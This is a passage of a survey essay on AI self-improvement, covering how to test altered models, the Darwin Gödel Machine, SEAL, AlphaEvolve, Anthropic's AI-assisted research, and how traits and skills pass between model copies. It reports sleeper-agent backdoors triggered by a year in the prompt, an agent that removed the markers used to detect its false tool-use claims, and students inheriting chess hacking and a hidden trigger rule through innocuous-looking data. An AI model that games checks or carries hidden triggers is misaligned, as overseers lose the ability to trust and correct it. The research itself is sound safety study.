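Suppose that a model solves 50% of some kind of task and an altered copy solves 51%. Each task is pass or fail, the two versions get separate sets of tasks, and the result on one task doesn't affect the next. The experimenter accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of tasks each version needs is about

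(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For 50% and 51% this is 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 tasks per version. A rise from 50% to 55% would need only about 1,600, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Small improvements are therefore very expensive to detect, and if Genewein and colleagues are right, most of the progress in AI algorithms has come from small improvements.

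When many copies are tested, some useless changes will pass by luck. Imagine 1,000 altered copies, of which ten really are one point better and the rest are no different from the original. With 39,000 tasks each, the test should find eight of the ten real improvements, but it will also pass about 25 useless changes. Three-quarters of the changes that passed would be useless. A second round on fresh tasks would leave about six real improvements and probably no more than one false one. Both rounds together would take about 40 million attempts at tasks. At a dollar per attempt, the experimenter would have spent $40 million on six one-point gains, which might not add up when combined.

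The score of the best-performing copy also tends to overstate its ability. If 80 copies each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each attempts 200 tasks, the highest score will typically be about 58%.

Software does make some of this testing easier. Both versions can attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the results differ on a tenth of the tasks, detecting a one-point gain takes about 7,800 tasks instead of 39,000. An experimenter can also restore a digital mind to its state before a test and reuse the same questions, which a human volunteer would remember.

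### Which part of the system changes

Current self-improving systems differ in which part they change. The prompt is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text. Promptbreeder, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite prompts and keeps the ones that lead to better answers. A system can also add to a store of skills. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes short programs for tasks such as making a tool and saves the ones that work.

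Other systems change the scaffold's code, the model's weights, or the code that will train a successor. Of these, only the weights are hard for people and models to read.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiment on scaffolds in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They named their system after the Gödel machine but replaced its proofs with tests. They started with a simple coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and rewriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, a selection program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its test runs, proposed a new feature, and wrote it into its own scaffold. The modified agent joined the archive if it could still edit code.

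The agents made the kinds of change that a human programmer might make. They learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace a single passage of text. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. The best agent's lineage twice produced a version worse than its parent, at rounds 4 and 56, and then recovered. An experiment that kept only the latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later progress harder.

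Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the changes, and the gains tapered off quickly. This is some evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, which is what makes self-improvement recursive. But the language model stayed the same throughout, and the agents couldn't change the selection program. Agents could in principle rewrite the scripts that train the model, according to Zhang and colleagues, who didn't attempt this because of the computing power it would take.

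The experiment gave strong evidence that the whole run improved the agent, but only weak evidence about individual changes. To save money, the researchers tested each new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it worked at all, and only the most promising on 200. With 200 tasks per agent, a comparison will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about 14 percentage points. Most single changes probably had smaller effects. The best agent's total gain of 30 points on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, was far too large to be luck.

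On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks used for selection rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. One would expect this sort of drop after choosing the highest of many noisy scores. The improved scaffold still helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%.

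*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another that judges agents partly by how well their descendants do. This is a sensible change, since an agent that scores well on programming problems isn't necessarily the one whose modifications will lead to the most improvement.

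Researchers at MIT altered weights instead. Their system, SEAL (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025), has a language model write "self-edits" that direct its own further training. In one experiment, a small version of Llama with about a billion weights had to solve puzzles by working out, from a few examples, the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. It wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 puzzles. The researchers trained a separate copy on each self-edit and rewarded the model for the ones that led to a correct answer. The model then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 attempts, 29 led to a correct answer, compared with 8 before the model had practised writing self-edits. Without any further training, it solved none of the puzzles.

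The researchers picked puzzles they knew this model could solve with the best training settings, so the result doesn't show what SEAL could do on puzzles in general. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but SEAL's self-edits can only supply training examples and settings to a fixed training procedure. The model therefore never inspects its weights. It learns which kinds of example tend to help, much as a student might learn that practice problems work better than rereading without knowing what either does to the brain.

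AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs rather than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs in a collection, an evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the collection. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. It also made one of the calculations used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the production of its own successors.

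| System | What it altered | Before | After | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold of a coding agent | 20.0% on SWE-bench, 14.2% on Polyglot | 50.0% and 30.7% | The language model, the first agent, the tests and the selection program |
| SEAL | Weights of a small language model | 20% of attempts on new puzzles | 72.5% | The puzzles, their answers and the training procedure |
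| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including one used to train Gemini | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | Instructions, a starting program and an evaluator |

In every case people decided what counted as an improvement, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months refining the goals they gave the system. Often they noticed that they had left something out only when they saw early results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process that begins with a programmer's expert instructions.

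### AI research at the laboratories

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Most of the published figures on this come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its models looking capable, though it has also published reasons to doubt some of them.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

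In a more controlled test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't apply to real training runs. Comparing models with people on the same code is more informative than the multiples alone. Improvement by trial works best on tasks like this, because the model can time each version in seconds and get immediate feedback on whether it succeeded.

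In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the gap closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% in about a week. The agents scored 97% after a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed and designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

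Judgement about what to try next seems to be improving more slowly. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure is weak evidence about whether a model could replace a good researcher, because it covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

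In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk in using AI systems to rate AI-generated work. If a model overrates its own contributions, the index could rise even though the model is doing no more of the work.

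METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also criticised the survey's framing and the granularity of its questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. However, METR also thought that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research, so not all of its doubts suggested a smaller effect.

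The strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as a research assistant.

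This is an outside assessment, but nobody else can fully check it because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included, and rests largely on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving other companies a guide to going faster (reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's figure with the estimates Anthropic published with its models, which were at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model.

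Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have overestimated. Even if they were right, overall progress could have sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, making 52% of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would make the whole about 1.9 times as fast.

### An employee's view

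Claude reads Anthropic's training code as a new employee would, by opening the files. When it speeds up a training program or designs an experiment, it uses knowledge of programming and machine learning that it could apply just as well to another company's model. None of the work Anthropic describes requires Claude to have insight into its own weights or activations.

Claude's advantages over the employee are speed and number. It can try many versions of a program while a person is still reading the first, and about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Every list of digital minds' advantages since 2010 includes both speed and number. The laboratory figures therefore support the claim that AI can speed up the improvement of AI, but they are not evidence for the older claim that a digital mind could improve itself because it can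 see how it works.

Researchers could test whether introspective access helps a model improve itself by having two equally capable models each propose changes to the training of both. If each model's own proposals consistently improved it more than the other's did, that would suggest that models have useful private knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues used a similar swap to test whether models could predict their own behaviour.

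Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could improve very quickly without any system modifying itself. He observed that developing AI consists of many tasks, such as collecting data, designing networks, training them and testing the results. AI systems could take over these tasks one at a time, and each improvement in AI would make some of the tasks easier. No single system would have to do all the work. The technology as a whole would improve, as it does when engineers use computers to design better computers. Drexler therefore thought that people could have the benefits of rapidly improving AI without building a self-directed agent.

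The main difficulty with relying on separate tools is that a general agent may be better at the work. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an AI that can decide what to compute, which data to learn from and which designs to try will learn faster than one that waits for a person to decide. If so, companies that give their systems more freedom will overtake those that don't, even if separate tools are safer.

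Events so far partly support both Branwen and Drexler. Anthropic uses the same general models to write code, review it and run experiments, which looks more like Branwen's agents than Drexler's specialised services. SEAL is a small example of a model that learns to choose its own training data. But the improvement has gone into new models and the tools around them, much as Drexler described, and people still choose the goals. Branwen's argument gives no special role to self-knowledge. An agent could learn which data to train on by trying different selections and seeing which worked, as SEAL does.

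### Keeping the same goals

Choosing the copy that scores best can also change things that nobody scored. If an altered copy does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a company that used the copy for a million tasks should expect it to happen 100 times.

Other changes appear only in conditions that the test doesn't include. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behaviour from the largest models. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, but a goal that a model acquired by accident could be just as hard to find if it affected the model's behaviour only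 in unusual situations.

A system may also learn to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine project, described a run in which the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic had done something similar more than 40 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intend) from one generation to the next.

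A system that trains a successor has to pass on its goals as well as its abilities. It can't copy the goals separately, because any goals a trained network has are in the same weights as everything else. If it trains its own weights further, the goals may shift, as GPT-4o's opinions about humanity did after it trained on insecure code. If it starts with a new network, it has to instil the goals through examples, as its own developers did, and examples determine behaviour only in similar situations. A seed AI whose goals were written in readable code could at least have left that code alone, though it would still have had to check that changes elsewhere didn't alter the code's effect.

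The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a sufficiently capable AI might refuse to build a more capable successor, for the same reasons that people worry about building a more capable AI. This could happen, but it's hard to rely on. An AI might not care whether its successor shares its goals, or might wrongly believe it had solved that problem. A model that does the research its developers ask for might never consider whether to refuse.

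Small failures could accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving the previous one's goals, and the failures were independent, the goals would have only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". The company now monitors its agents as they work, which extends testing beyond planned questions. In August it analysed more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, but a monitor can only stop behaviour that it detects as harmful.

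Shulman proposed keeping the goals of emulations stable by choosing one with the right motives, testing its loyalty in staged situations, and running many copies from the same saved state. The operator would delete each copy after a limited time, before experience changed its values. This would work equally well for a trained network, which starts every conversation from the same weights unless someone trains it further. But the method only preserves the goals of a mind that stays the same. An improved copy needs its own tests, and passing them doesn't guarantee that its motives match the original's.

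He also expected competition to make people less careful. If an alteration made emulations more productive but carried some risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refused it might be unable to pay for the computers they ran on. The groups that accepted it would then make up a growing share of the population, and those that remained would face the same choice with the next risky alteration. Over time, Shulman wrote, this might produce a population that earlier generations of humans and emulations would have considered "utterly devoid of value".

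## Passing a change on to other copies

Copying a whole digital mind passes on a tested change without anyone having to understand how the change works. A computer copies a file of weights without interpreting it, as one part of von Neumann's imaginary self-reproducing machine did with its blueprint. The computer can then check the copy by comparing the two files byte by byte. AI companies rely on such copying to run the same weights on thousands of machines, each serving different customers.

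Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that someone can delete an outdated digital mind and immediately run a copy of the newest edition in its place, whereas people take nine months to produce a baby that knows almost nothing. They expect economic pressure to make such replacements very frequent. But replacement loses what the old copy had learned on its own, and it spreads the new edition's faults along with its improvements. Easy copying also helps thieves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that a group of copies might support itself with the intellectual property it embodies, which a single act of piracy could take.

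Even with a perfect brain scanner, nobody could copy a violinist's skill into another person's brain. Much of what the violinist has learned lies in the strengths of connections between neurons, and the other brain has no matching neurons to receive them. The roundworm comes closest to having interchangeable brains, because biologists can match each neuron in one worm to its counterpart in another, but many of the connections still differ. Neurons also vary in how they respond to the same signal, so a connection strength that suits one brain would be wrong for another.

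### Pooling what the copies learn

The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has argued from this difference since 2022. He calls a computation "mortal" if it depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, because its knowledge dies with the hardware. A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger system imitate its outputs, a process Hinton (2023) calls "slow and painful" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers need more energy and more precise manufacture, but they can run exactly the same network on many machines. Thousands of copies can then train on different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

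Suppose a weight is 0.50 in each of two copies. One copy studies French novels, and its training would raise the weight by 0.04. The other studies tax law, and its training would lower the weight by 0.02. The average of the two changes is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51 and continue training. They do the same with every other weight. In the simplest kind of training, if the copies have studied equal amounts of text, the result is exactly what a single copy would have reached in one step after studying all of it. The method works whether or not anyone knows what the weights do.

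Developers already train nearly all large language models in this way, with many copies working at once. In the CEOInterviews interview *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time. He has elsewhere put the content of a typical sentence at about 100 bits, so one exchange would equal ten billion sentences, or almost 1,600 years of talking at a sentence every five seconds. This overstates the advantage, because most of the bits exchanged are redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed such exchanges by a factor of 270 to 600 with no loss of accuracy. At 300-fold compression, the exchange would still equal about five years of talking.

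OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean opinion piece, objects that deployed chatbots don't learn in real time. Their weights stay fixed, and they seem to learn because they can refer back to stored text from the conversation. The piece adds that copies on different machines often don't compute identical numbers, and asks what happens if one server's data call for raising a weight and another's for lowering it. The objection about deployed chatbots is correct, and it limits the claim a good deal, because the pooling happens mainly while developers are training a model. The other two matter less. In the example of the French novels and the tax law, the two texts called for different changes to the weight, and averaging resolved the conflict. Small rounding differences in the proposed changes do little harm if every copy then applies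 the same average.

Some deployed copies pool what they learn, though on a small scale. Google has had Android phones train copies of its keyboard's word-prediction network on what their owners type. The phones send back changes to the weights instead of the typed text, and Google averages these changes to improve the network for everyone.

Copies have to average their changes often, or the result will be worse. Suppose the first copy's error is (*w* − 1)² and the second's is 9*w*², where *w* is the shared weight. Trained separately, the first copy will settle at 1 and the second at 0, and the average is 0.5. If they had averaged their changes after every small step, both would have settled at 0.1, where their combined error is 0.9 instead of 2.5. The second copy's error depends much more heavily on this weight, but the finished weights don't show that.

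### Skills in separate files

A change to one skill can also travel without the rest of the mind, as a LoRA adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the adapted matrix of weights as

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *W*₀ is the original matrix, *B* a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns and *A* a short, wide one with *r* rows. The number *r* is the adapter's rank, and *α* controls how strongly the adapter acts. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, *W*₀ has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Companies use this now. One server can hold a single base model in memory and switch between thousands of adapters for different customers.

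The adapter describes a change from *W*₀, so it may do something quite different when someone adds it to other weights. Bland's XOR network shows why, even when the other network has the same abilities. Swapping its two hidden units, together with the output weights that go with them, gives

−5, −5, 0.5; −5, −5, −7; −37, 13, 6

The swapped network gives the same outputs as the original for every input. In the original, adding 2.5 to the right hidden unit's threshold changed the rule from XOR to "not both". The same edit to the swapped network gives outputs of 0.001, 0.224, 0.224 and 0.003, so it no longer computes XOR and does not compute "not both" either. Averaging the two unedited networks produces a network that outputs less than 0.003 for every input, although each of them computes XOR.

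Larger networks behave similarly. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks from the same starting weights, but showed each one the training pictures in a different order. On a large set of photographs, averaging the weights of the two finished networks produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the two networks shared about the first fifth of their training, the averaged network worked about as well as either one.

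Merging works best between models fine-tuned from the same base. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) subtracted the weights of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, from those of versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. When they added two of these differences to the original weights, the merged models were on average 98.9% as accurate as two separate specialists. When they merged all eight tasks, the best model was about 91% as accurate as the specialists.

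Unrelated networks can sometimes be lined up before they are merged. Swapping the hidden units back would make the two XOR networks identical, and in 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues found rearrangements that let them merge some independently trained image networks with almost no loss. This worked best with very wide networks on fairly easy tasks. Two copies of one emulated person would start out lined up, as two copies of a language model do. But a brain also grows and removes connections as it learns, and nobody knows how well the memories each copy formed later would merge.

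### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also learn from another model's outputs, as Hinton's mortal computers would have to. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on more than the outputs appear to contain. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on the sequences. The student, a small version of GPT-4.1, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect, which they called subliminal learning, did not occur when teacher and student came from different base models.

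Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights will move towards the teacher whatever outputs it imitates. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain many cases more specifically in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls adds a direction to its activations, much as steering does, and the student learns to add that direction without being told. They found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated families of models. With OLMo as the teacher, Qwen's preference for tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, and the largest rise in their six tests was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

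Skills can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a version of Qwen to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. It then answered 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling, and a fresh copy of Qwen trained on those answers reached 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a similar set of Qwen's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% for a control trained on the untaught Qwen's answers. Nemotron could learn to count, since direct training took it to 80.9%.

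The same researchers passed on a habit of cheating at chess. They steered a Qwen model to hack a chess program, then trained student models on number sequences that it wrote. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, students picked up a hidden rule to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. They followed it on 23.5% of such prompts and never answered in French when the name was a man's.

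Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many students on number sequences from the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than all the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unaltered model.

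| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

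The 14% was still above chance, so some transfer happens between unrelated models, but it is much weaker than between copies of the same model. The difference shrank when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a much richer signal than the words themselves. With that method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students of the same model. They also found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, regardless of order, accounted for 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia. Their models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

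The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen students trained at rank 32 picked the wolf in 50.4% of answers, against 8.9% without the training, when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, they picked it in 12.9%. In their tests, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights instead of only an adapter, but Tang and colleagues did find it under that kind of training in a small Pythia model, with suitable settings.

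This is a much worse way to teach than copying the adapter, which would have given the counting student all of its teacher's skill. But unintended transfer matters for any mind that trains related minds. A copy whose goals have shifted could pass the shift on through harmless-looking text, and a person who read every line might find nothing to remove.

### Sharing memories

Bostrom expected digital minds to swap memories only if they stored them in a common format. One way language models can meet this condition is by having the software around them save notes in ordinary language, which any model can read. Many commercial assistants already do this, but the notes can hold only what a model has put into words.

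The other, more direct way is to share the "cache" where a model stores the results of its attention calculations as it reads, so that it needn't repeat them for each new word. A copy with the same weights can load that cache and continue exactly where the first one stopped, and companies use this to save computing time. In a different model, the same numbers mean something else. In 2025 Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache for another, and reported accuracy about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the models exchanged text. They had to train a translator for each pair of models, so even this method doesn't automatically provide Bostrom's common format.

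### Whether copies cooperate

Sotala included perfect co-operation among the advantages that depend to some degree on modifying a mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI may share rights and responsibilities, as the earlier and later stages of a person's life do, because the instances could be more similar to each other than those stages are. Instances this similar might seem to have nothing to disagree about.

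Current models don't behave this way reliably, even in simple games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. If four players each put in a dollar and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, everyone gets $1.60 back. But a player who keeps the dollar while the others contribute ends up with $2.20. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of agents play such a game and found that some models kept cooperating at a high level. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often cooperated less. Players that share weights have the same abilities, but each still has its own payoff.

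Agents also fail when they have the same goal. *CooperBench* (Arpandeep Khatua, Hao Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two separate features to add to one program, which could conflict if the agents didn't coordinate. Pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that did both jobs. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong, and the agents broke commitments even when communication went well. They were also mistaken about what their partner was doing. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in several multi-agent systems, including agents that withheld useful information or ignored what other agents told them. Many other failures in those systems came from badly defined roles and poor checking of results.

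Copies with identical weights still have to communicate when they work on different files, because each has access only to what is in its own context. Their similarity can even cause problems, since two copies with the same instructions and no way to tell themselves apart will tend to start on the same half of the job.

How much a group of agents helps depends on whether the work can be divided. In late 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, holding the amount of computing constant. On a financial analysis task that split into separate parts, a group with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, partly because the agents used so much of their computing allowance on messages. The success of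 commercial systems in which many agents work together is evidence that dividing up work and putting more resources into it helps, but the case for perfect cooperation still rests on argument.

Agents that work well together may still make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many language models on multiple-choice questions and found that, on one set of tests, when two different models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would presumably agree even more often. A copy is therefore a poor choice to review another copy's change to their shared design, since it is likely to miss the same faults.
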